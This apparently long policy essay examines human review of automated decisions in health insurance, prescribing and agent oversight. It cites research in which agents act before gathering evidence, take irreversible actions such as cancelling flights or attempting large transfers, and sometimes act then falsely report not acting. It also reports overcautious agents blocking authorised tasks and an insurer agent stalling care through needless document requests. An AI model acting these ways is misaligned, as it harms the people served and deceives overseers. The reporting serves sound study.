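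Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to agree in advance to pay for a knee operation, a step called prior authorisation. An agent compares the patient's records with the insurer's criteria. It can approve the operation in seconds if the records meet the criteria, and otherwise it passes the file to a doctor, who may still approve it.

### The rules for health cover

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. About half of them choose a private version, called Medicare Advantage. Before one of these plans refuses all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said in 2024 that plans may use software to help decide but must consider each patient's circumstances. A plan may not stop paying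 for a nursing home just because an algorithm predicted that the patient would be well by a certain date. CMS proposed further rules on AI in these plans later that year but did not adopt them.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. It also allows only licensed clinicians to determine medical necessity. Read literally, the second rule would require a clinician for approvals too, but the ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, so the more natural reading is that software may still approve care.

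Other states followed in 2025 with different wording. Texas forbids automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", whereas Nebraska's law, in effect since January 2026, only forbids using AI as the sole basis for one. If software recommends a refusal and a doctor agrees after reading the file, the insurer has complied with Nebraska's law, but a patient in Texas could argue that the software partly made the decision. Maryland's law resembles California's. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

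These laws leave out many patients because states cannot regulate the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves. Such plans cover more than 60 per cent of Americans with insurance through work. Federal rules do not require these plans to consult a health professional about a medical judgment until the patient appeals.

### The case for reviewing only refusals

In 2023 Medicare Advantage plans decided about 50 million requests and refused 3.2 million of them, or 64 in every 1,000. If each review takes ten minutes, a doctor needs about 11 hours to review those 64 refusals and 167 hours to review all 1,000 requests.

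A patient who is wrongly refused cover bears most of the loss, as a wrongly refused borrower does, because she must pay for the operation herself or go without it. The insurer has staff who look for overpayments but has less reason to look for wrongful refusals, which save it money. Appeals could expose these errors, but patients and their doctors appealed only about 12 per cent of refusals in 2023. More than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

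That success rate overstates how often plans are wrong, because people tend to appeal their strongest cases and often send new documents. The US health department's inspector general avoided this problem by having doctors examine a sample of refusals from 2019. They found that 13 per cent of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 would include about 400,000 wrong ones.

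Another, simpler reason to review refusals is that the agent is overruling a surgeon who has examined the patient, when it has not. An agent that approves the operation agrees with the surgeon, so a second clinician's opinion is more useful when the agent refuses.

### The case against

The surgeon may be wrong, though, and earns money from operating. In a trial published in 2002, patients with knee arthritis did no better after keyhole surgery than after a sham operation. If an insurer automatically approves that surgery, the patient takes on the risks of an operation for no benefit. Reviewing only refusals cannot protect that patient, so an insurer should also have clinicians review approvals of procedures that are both dangerous and often unnecessary.

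Requiring human review only for refusals makes it cheaper to pay small claims than to refuse them. If a proper review costs $40, an insurer saves money by paying any doubtful claim below that amount. Most patients will welcome this, but a dishonest clinic could split its bills into $39 claims. The insurer can catch this by adding up each clinic's claims.

An agent can also stop care without refusing it, which is a harder problem. It can ask for another scan, return a form as incomplete or leave the request unanswered. As with split payments, training can cause this unintentionally if developers penalise the agent for sending files to a doctor but not for asking for more documents. Unnecessary requests for documents are hard to spot because others will be reasonable, since an insurer cannot judge an operation without the scan.

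Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have generally had seven days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. If a plan misses the deadline, the patient can appeal as though the plan had refused. A rule that requires human review only for refusals would work better with a similar deadline, after which any request the agent had not fully approved would go to a clinician.

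### Medicare's WISeR experiment

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS introduced it for selected services in six states as part of a six-year test called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Six companies, one for each state, use AI to assess the requests. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, CMS says that a qualified clinician must review every denial. EFF has sued for records about the software because so little is known about it.

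The only approval rates so far come from Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62 per cent of requests there received initial approval, rising to 84 per cent after physician review. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had initially failed, which suggests they were doing more than signing off on the system's results.

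The figures also suggest that first-stage decisions are a poor guide to what Medicare should cover, though some of the 22 may only have lacked a document. They do not show how many of the 16 final refusals or the 62 initial approvals were wrong. As Medicare Policy Initiative cautions, they cover a short period in one state. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90 per cent of requests, but for a different mix of services.

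The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse. CMS says it will penalise them financially for inappropriate denials. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says CMS once paid auditors contingency fees, which led to denials and a large backlog of appeals. Under WISeR, a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. If a hospital won't risk going unpaid, the patient never gets an appeal, so a low appeal rate would not be evidence that the refusals were right.

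In a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked for the missing data: how many requests the companies approved, refused and "dismissed", the main reasons for dismissal, and how long each stage took. The dismissal figures matter because a company could report few refusals while dismissing many requests as incomplete. The Office of Sen. Cantwell's *Snapshot Report*, which opposes the programme, cites data from 16 hospitals in Washington state showing longer waits.

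According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, the programme's impact is likely to be modest in the first year, because few patients use the services and most of the spending goes on skin substitutes, which clinicians use to treat wounds. CMS has delayed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation. In May 2026 Congress's auditor concluded that WISeR counts as a rule, which an agency must submit to Congress before it takes effect. Democrats in both chambers then introduced resolutions to repeal it.

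### Refusals signed in 1.2 seconds

Requiring a clinician to sign off on refusals does little if the clinician signs without reviewing the case. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

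The doctors spent about 100 hours on the claims in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours. Many of the claims were for inexpensive tests, so paying them might have cost Cigna less than reviewing them properly. Batch signing let Cigna refuse them at almost no cost, while a doctor's name still appeared on every refusal.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payments to doctors. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. That is a fair point about *L*, since an unpaid bill usually does less harm than a missed operation. But the patient may have to pay the bill and may avoid the same test next time.

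Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed. One issue was that their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge did not rule on whether Cigna had wrongly refused any claim.

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit filed in November 2023, the company used these estimates to cut off payment for Medicare Advantage patients whose own doctors said they needed more care. One of them, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died, according to the lawsuit. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care planning and that clinicians make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

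The lawsuit also alleges that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate, meaning that 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed. According to the lawsuit, about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. The other 9,980 refusals might be mostly right or mostly wrong, and finding out would require reviewing a random sample of them.

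In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, which rest largely on UnitedHealth's promise that its clinicians would make the decisions. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, reports that the court has since ordered UnitedHealth to disclose the algorithm in discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence. The disclosure may show how often UnitedHealth's staff departed from the algorithm's estimates, which matters more to the case than how accurate the estimates were on average.

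### Pricing and claims outside health cover

Car, home and life insurers generally don't need a person to decide refusals. The main American guidance is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state regulators, adopted in December 2023 and about half the states have since issued. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for managing AI, match their controls to the possible harm to consumers, and answer for systems they buy from others. How strict the controls should be depends partly on how much humans are involved, so an insurer may let an agent refuse a claim if its other safeguards are adequate.

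This flexibility suits car claims, where many losses are small, but a trigger that covers only refusals would miss some serious losses. If an agent approves a claim for a wrecked car but values the car at $6,000 when it was worth $9,000, the driver is $3,000 short. The trigger should treat a payment below the amount claimed as a partial refusal.

Pricing needs a different approach because it often involves no refusal, so a small overcharge to every driver would escape review, as the bank's misread fee table did. Colorado's approach is a 2021 law that forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected groups. Its detailed governance rules applied first to life insurance, in 2023, and have covered private car insurance and health plans since October 2025. Like the discrimination claims against Workday, the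 law can address a pattern across a group but not a mistake about one driver.

The EU's AI Act covers less. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but no other kind of insurance. A separate entry covers public authorities' decisions about someone's right to healthcare. The insurance entry does not mention claims, so an agent that prices a health policy is high-risk under it, but an agent that refuses to pay for an operation under the same policy is not. This distinction is hard to justify by the stakes, because being refused cancer treatment can harm a patient more than paying a higher premium. If the refusal was solely automated, the patient may still have the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR.

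### Software that a doctor can check

In American law, whether software used in treatment is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. Since 2016, some decision-support software has been exempt. To qualify, it must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

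In the revision, the FDA also relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This seems sensible, because listing poor alternatives would not help a doctor judge the good one.

The exemption depends on whether the software allows a clinician to review its reasoning. If a hospital gives her forty seconds for each patient, she may accept every recommendation without reading it, and the software can still be exempt. An agent that treats patients without a clinician differs because nobody is there to review its reasoning.

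### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has let such an agent renew prescriptions since January 2026. Under an agreement with the state, the company Doctronic may renew about 190 medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The agent checks the patient's identity, pill bottle and a database of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. It cannot handle controlled drugs or change a dose.

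Doctronic's agent may approve a prescription renewal, but it must pass doubtful cases to a physician. The rules on health insurance similarly let AI approve treatment but require human review of refusals. With renewals, however, the main danger is a wrong approval, because the patient may take a drug that has become unsafe for her. When an insurer wrongly approves a treatment, a doctor has at least recommended it. Utah therefore requires physicians to review the agent's approvals too, and reduces this review as the agent handles more cases.

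Under the contract signed in October 2025, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients overall before the pharmacy receives them. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5 to 10 per cent of all renewals each month. Fortune (2026) instead reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) repeats this.

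The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 medicines average little more than one patient per medicine. Counting by category would be better but still too coarse. The contract's list puts flecainide, which can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, in the same cardiovascular category as common blood pressure tablets, so the agent could complete its 250 cardiovascular renewals without ever renewing a flecainide prescription.

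### What the pilot has found

The state has published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), the agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent. They thought 31 per cent of the cases passed to them had not needed to be passed on.

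If those rates held for the next 1,000 patients, about 65 would receive a renewal that a physician would have wanted to look into first. The physician would find out only after the pharmacy had the prescription. Most of these renewals would probably do no harm, since a physician who wants a test doesn't necessarily think the drug is wrong. But the 91 per cent may also be too high, because the physicians judged each case on the information that the agent had gathered and could easily miss a problem that it never asked about.

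Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, although the company expected to automate them soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The agent completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, according to state data obtained by journalists and cited by Nonalgorithmic. Doctronic has claimed 97 per cent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had also found that the agent might be vulnerable to deliberate attempts to trick it, a weakness that a count of ordinary patients would not reveal.

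The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill, which answers the objection only until that phase of the pilot ends.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives a better answer. It argues that ordinary renewals are often cursory too, since a covering doctor may approve a queue of them with little review of each, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Running out of medicine also harms patients. However, the memorandum concedes that missing records matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers.

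The same memorandum proposed removing flecainide from the list and requiring patients on certain blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about 90 days. The state has since dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). These drug-specific limits are effect triggers, and they protect a patient on a blood thinner regardless of how many other people the agent has served safely.

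### Counting cases and passing a test

Doctronic's contract requires benchmarks for agreement with physicians but gives no pass mark. Two later Utah pilots set pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the pilot for Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the pilot for Nolla, which prescribes acne creams.

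| Pilot | Review before issue | Review afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% monthly | No figure |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% monthly | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

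A hard stop is a reason the patient must not get the drug without a physician. With 91 per cent agreement, Doctronic's agent would have failed both tests, assuming the pilots count disagreements the same way.

Even with a pass mark, there may be too few cases to reveal the errors that matter most. If 5 per cent of Nolla's patients have a hard stop, the first 100 patients would include about five, and an agent that caught all five could still be missing nearly half of such cases in the long run. The stakes are low for acne cream, but for a riskier drug the state should count hard-stop cases rather than patients, or test the agent on invented ones before it treats anybody. Replacing the model should restart the count, as it should for a bank's payment limit.

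None of these agreements can waive federal law. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Gerke, Parikh and Cohen questions whether the Doctronic pilot is legal, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*.

Utah is now drafting a general law. Under the draft of 24 November, an AI system could act without "meaningful review" only under a special agreement like Doctronic's. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists what would not count as meaningful review: checking only a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete, letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it, and giving the clinician too many cases or too little time or information. The review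 in Doctronic's later phases would fall short on the first two points. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each case would fall short on the last, but the draft governs clinical care, so it would not stop an insurer from refusing claims that way.

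## What human review and deliberation achieve once triggered

Utah's draft implies that meaningful review requires the time, information and authority that define enhanced human review, as well as a reviewer who is competent to judge the case and has no reason to fear using that authority. The draft mostly conveys these requirements by listing what does not count as meaningful review.

Suppose a bank's agent proposes to refuse a loan and an officer must review the refusal. If she has never assessed a loan, she can't recognise a bad refusal. If she sees only a score, she has no other evidence to check it against. If she has only thirty seconds, she won't open the applicant's payslips. And if the software lets her comment on the refusal but not reverse it, the refusal will stand even if she disagrees.

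A reviewer's fear of being penalised for overriding an algorithm is easy to overlook, because it depends on how the organisation treats her afterwards. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted staff to keep patients' nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the length estimated by the algorithm nH Predict. An employee with that target has good reason to follow the estimate, even if she has formal authority to depart from it.

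### What the rules ask of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to review each decision.

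Colorado instead gives people a right to ask for a review after an adverse outcome. According to a summary by Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have training for the review, authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors. The reviewer must also consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

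The ban on defaulting will be hard to enforce because, as the US Chamber of Commerce objected, a careful reviewer will often agree with a good tool. The duty to consider primary evidence is easier to check, since the bank can log whether the reviewer opened the payslips. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that Colorado's draft rules also stress the independence of the review.

The reviewer also depends on the developer, who must supply instructions for meaningful review, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law wanted these instructions to explain, where appropriate, how to find the main factors behind an output. It also wanted the notice to a rejected applicant to describe what any human reviewer did. For example, an employer might have to state that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers'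 scores.

Singapore's IMDA framework specifically addresses AI agents and calls for human approval before they act. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add checkpoints of their own. Each approval request should be short and make the risk clear. If a plan is complex, editing it may work better than accepting or rejecting it whole. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require reviewers to write down their reasons.

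| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person can step in | While the system is in use | After an adverse outcome, on request | Before the action, at set checkpoints |
| Competence | Competence and training | Training for the review | Expertise in the field, and training in how agents fail |
| Information | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output | Primary evidence, plus the system's inputs, limits and main factors | A short request that makes the risk clear |
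| Time | Not mentioned | Not in the definition | Very quick answers are a warning sign |
| Authority | Disregard, reverse or stop | Approve, modify or override | Approve, reject or edit |
| Protection from penalty | Not mentioned | Not in the definition | Not among the listed measures |
| Force | Binding from December 2027 | Binding from January 2027 | Voluntary |

Under Singapore's framework, an officer would see a loan refusal before it took effect. In Colorado, the bank could refuse the loan without a review, and the applicant would then have to ask for one. Article 14 would require the bank to have someone able to reverse the refusal, but that person might never open the applicant's file.

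IMDA also wants organisations to audit their reviewers, and treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. The rate by itself is a weak measure of how carefully someone reviews. If 2 per cent of payments are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones and stops 1 per cent of the correct ones overrides about 2.2 per cent of all payments. A colleague who stops one payment in fifty at random has nearly the same override rate but catches only about 2 per cent of the wrong payments. If a better agent reduces the error rate to 0.2 per cent, the first reviewer's override rate falls by about half, even though she is just as careful.

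Regulators face the same difficulty with Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that they can see whether a provider assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could catch a mistake. It adds that this ability "decays precisely when the system is good", because people get little practice at disagreeing with it.

### Do people catch the errors?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight expected of them. Green argues that these policies do harm because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame to the employee at the end of the process. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm, and then produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works.

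Several later experiments support his doubts. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers controlled for the quality of the CVs, so participants may have used the advice to break ties and might have resisted it if one candidate had been clearly better. But near-ties are common in hiring, and a reviewer who always follows the AI's recommendation in such cases will pass on its bias.

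Professionals may also fail to catch discriminatory AI advice. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and because it had no group working without AI, it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

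That comparison matters because a tool can mislead people and still help them overall. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure is a share of the errors, not an error rate. If software cut mistakes from ten per hundred scans to four, and automation bias caused nearly half of those four, patients would still be better off.

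Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they still often are. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. The least experienced read about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

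### Approvals and alerts at work

Outside the laboratory, people approve most of what an agent asks to do. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. A high rate may be reasonable, since most of the requests are harmless. But someone who has approved many harmless requests in a row can easily miss one that would delete a database.

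Other figures that Anthropic published in February show that new users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. That works for a programmer who is at her desk and can usually undo the damage, but a borrower whose loan an agent refuses has nobody watching the agent on his behalf.

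Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 alerts to doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode 53 per cent, and the researchers judged about half of the overrides in a sample to be appropriate. At those rates, doctors wrongly dismiss about 25 of every 100 alerts and have good reason to dismiss about 28 more. The needless alerts make wrongful dismissals more likely, because doctors come to expect that the next alert will be needless too.

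Rare errors are also harder to see. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search pictures for a target such as a tool. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. So the catch rate *d*, used in the formula for when review is worthwhile, will probably fall as the agent improves, even with the same reviewer.

### Where review helped

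Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the county's software show some workers wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared decisions by the county's workers with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the workers and would have been 20 under the algorithm.

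Unlike the participants in the hiring experiment, these workers had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own grounds for thinking a score was wrong. They also knew the work before the software arrived.

A broader comparison by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) fits this explanation. It combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were already better than the AI at the task. This suggests that reviewing a very accurate agent's decisions is less likely to improve them unless the reviewer has information that the agent lacks. The loan officer, for example, is more useful if she phones the applicant about a missing payslip than if she rereads the file the agent has already processed.

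When reviewers see the AI's recommendation also matters. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by having them decide before seeing the recommendation. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. People liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation that chooses review software by user satisfaction may pick a less effective design.

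### More reasoning by the model

An agent can also deliberate without a person, and the method that takes the fewest resources is to have the model reason further before it acts. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested compulsory self-questioning in a game based on the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one sweet now or two later. At each of 20 steps, the model could wait or eat its marshmallow and end the run with one point. If it waited to the end, it earned two. The model had to question itself with a special tool in half the conditions and could choose whether to use the tool in the rest.

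Across 84,540 runs with eight models, compulsory self-questioning slightly raised the odds of eating at any given step, by 10 per cent. About 17 per cent of runs ended early, and if the risk were the same at every step, that increase in odds would raise the share to about 18.5 per cent. Telling the model to play a child instead of an adult raised the odds more than eightfold.

The game is also very different from a bank. The rules let the model eat whenever it liked, so ending a run early broke no instruction, and a model playing a child who craves sweets may have been playing the part well. The self-questioning tool gave the model no new facts. Most of the models were small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that the setting does not represent real use. Their result is a reason not to assume that forced reflection makes an agent safer, but it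 is not good evidence that reflection makes a modern agent more dangerous.

In the same study, the models whose explanations contained more reasoning words contradicted themselves more often. The contradiction rate rose from 0.4 per cent in the quarter with the fewest such words to 1.9 per cent in the quarter with the most. The correlation is very weak, but reviewers should at least not treat a long explanation as a sign of a sound decision.

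Other research suggests that the value of extra reasoning depends on the problem. Reasoning can help a model use the information it has, but it cannot supply information that is missing. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that many attempts to trick a model succeeded less often when it had more computing time to reason. But AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline questions that nobody could answer, found that training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse at declining, on average.

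### Gathering evidence

An agent could look for evidence, such as a payslip, before it decides. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents do this. If a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, for example, the agent should look up the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that the rules allow a refund. If it pays without these checks, it may still be right, but only by luck.

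The study covered ten combinations of model and software, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks that called for a single action, the agents made between 37 and 67 per cent of their attempts to act before they had all the required evidence. But when they collected the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93 per cent of the time.

In a further experiment on 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents still acted in about half of the runs. Adding irrelevant records led the agents to look up more information but did not clearly make them more cautious. A warning that missing evidence does not make an action safe did not clearly make them more cautious either. A rule that an agent must investigate before it acts is therefore too vague. The rule should name the records the agent needs, and software should check that the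 agent has them.

The same models did much better when they only had to judge proposed actions. Three of the combinations judged correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases, but succeeded in at most 52 per cent of the same cases when they had to investigate and act themselves. This gives some support to having a separate model check an action just before it happens, provided someone gives that model the evidence.

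### Do agents pause before they do something irreversible?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents take more care over actions they cannot undo, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one detail. In one version the agent should act, while in the other something is missing, contradictory or dangerous, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets half the tasks right but no complete pairs.

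The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right. On average, the models succeeded in 81 per cent of the tasks that called for action, but in 59 per cent of those that called for restraint. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as deleting a file. They correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of these tasks, compared with 61.8 per cent of tasks that only asked for information.

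Some of the failures would have been expensive. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer 5 million dollars and failed only because the simulated account held too little. In 2.6 per cent of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed that it had not. A reviewer who read only the agent's report, and not the log of its actions, would miss these cases.

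In 74 per cent of failures on tasks where the problem emerged along the way, the agent had already seen the warning sign and carried on, so more investigation would not have prevented them.

Language models wrote the tasks, and each tested model attempted each task once. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, so the scores may be out of date. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, held back correctly more often than it acted correctly, which suggests that developers can improve restraint. But Liu and colleagues found that a model's skill at completing tasks hardly predicted its skill at stopping. A bank that upgrades its agent because the new model completes more tasks should therefore test separately whether the new model stops when it should.

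### Policy tied to tools

If agents can't reliably recognise when an action is serious, something else should decide when they must stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that a policy attached to particular tools should define what counts as high-impact, rather than leaving the model to infer it from the wording of a request. The model can misjudge what is sensitive, and someone can persuade it that a risky action is routine. Where to require approval is also often a legal or business decision, so it belongs in settings that the organisation writes down and applies consistently.

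In this design, software checks each action before the tool carries it out, and stops the action if a required detail is missing, if the agent cannot confirm the current state of the records, or if nobody has clearly approved that particular step. If a manager tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent has to ask which Sarah, how much and why. It then states exactly what it will do and waits for approval.

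The design was tested on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of these the agent should have stopped, and in the other 24 it had everything it needed to proceed. With no policy, GPT-4o stopped in 53 per cent of the hazardous tasks. Written instructions to be careful raised this to 83 per cent, and the software checks raised it to 90 per cent. However, with the written instructions the model completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, compared with 19 with no policy and 22 with the software checks.

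The effect of written instructions varied by model. GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models completed more authorised tasks with them than without, so an organisation would have to test its own model. The software checks gave steadier results, stopping 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous tasks across seven models.

These results are preliminary, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say. With only 24 authorised tasks, each one changes the score by about 4 percentage points. For two of the models, the checks still blocked a quarter of the authorised tasks. The researchers also built the hazardous tasks around the same three gaps that the software checks for, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of hazard. They recommend that the model that judges whether the user has approved an action be given only the user's latest message, but the one they tested was given the whole conversation.

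Their argument about who should decide is stronger than the experiment, and it fits the findings on restraint. IMDA similarly advises building limits on higher-risk actions into the system instead of relying on instructions to the model. But rules based only on which tool the agent uses are not enough. A payment tool still needs a set amount that triggers review, and a policy for a web browser will either be very strict or restrict almost nothing, because an agent can use a browser for almost anything.

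Tencent, the Chinese technology company, partly addresses this problem in its programming agent, which IMDA describes. A user can give standing approval to a type of command, but the software asks for approval again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. This brings back some judgement about what looks risky, but only to add reviews. An agent can reasonably request a review that the policy does not require, as long as it can never skip a required one because it is confident that the action is safe.

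### A second reviewer and a waiting period

Article 14 requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses by public authorities. Two reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of errors will together catch 84 per cent if they fail independently, but still only 60 per cent if they always miss the same errors.

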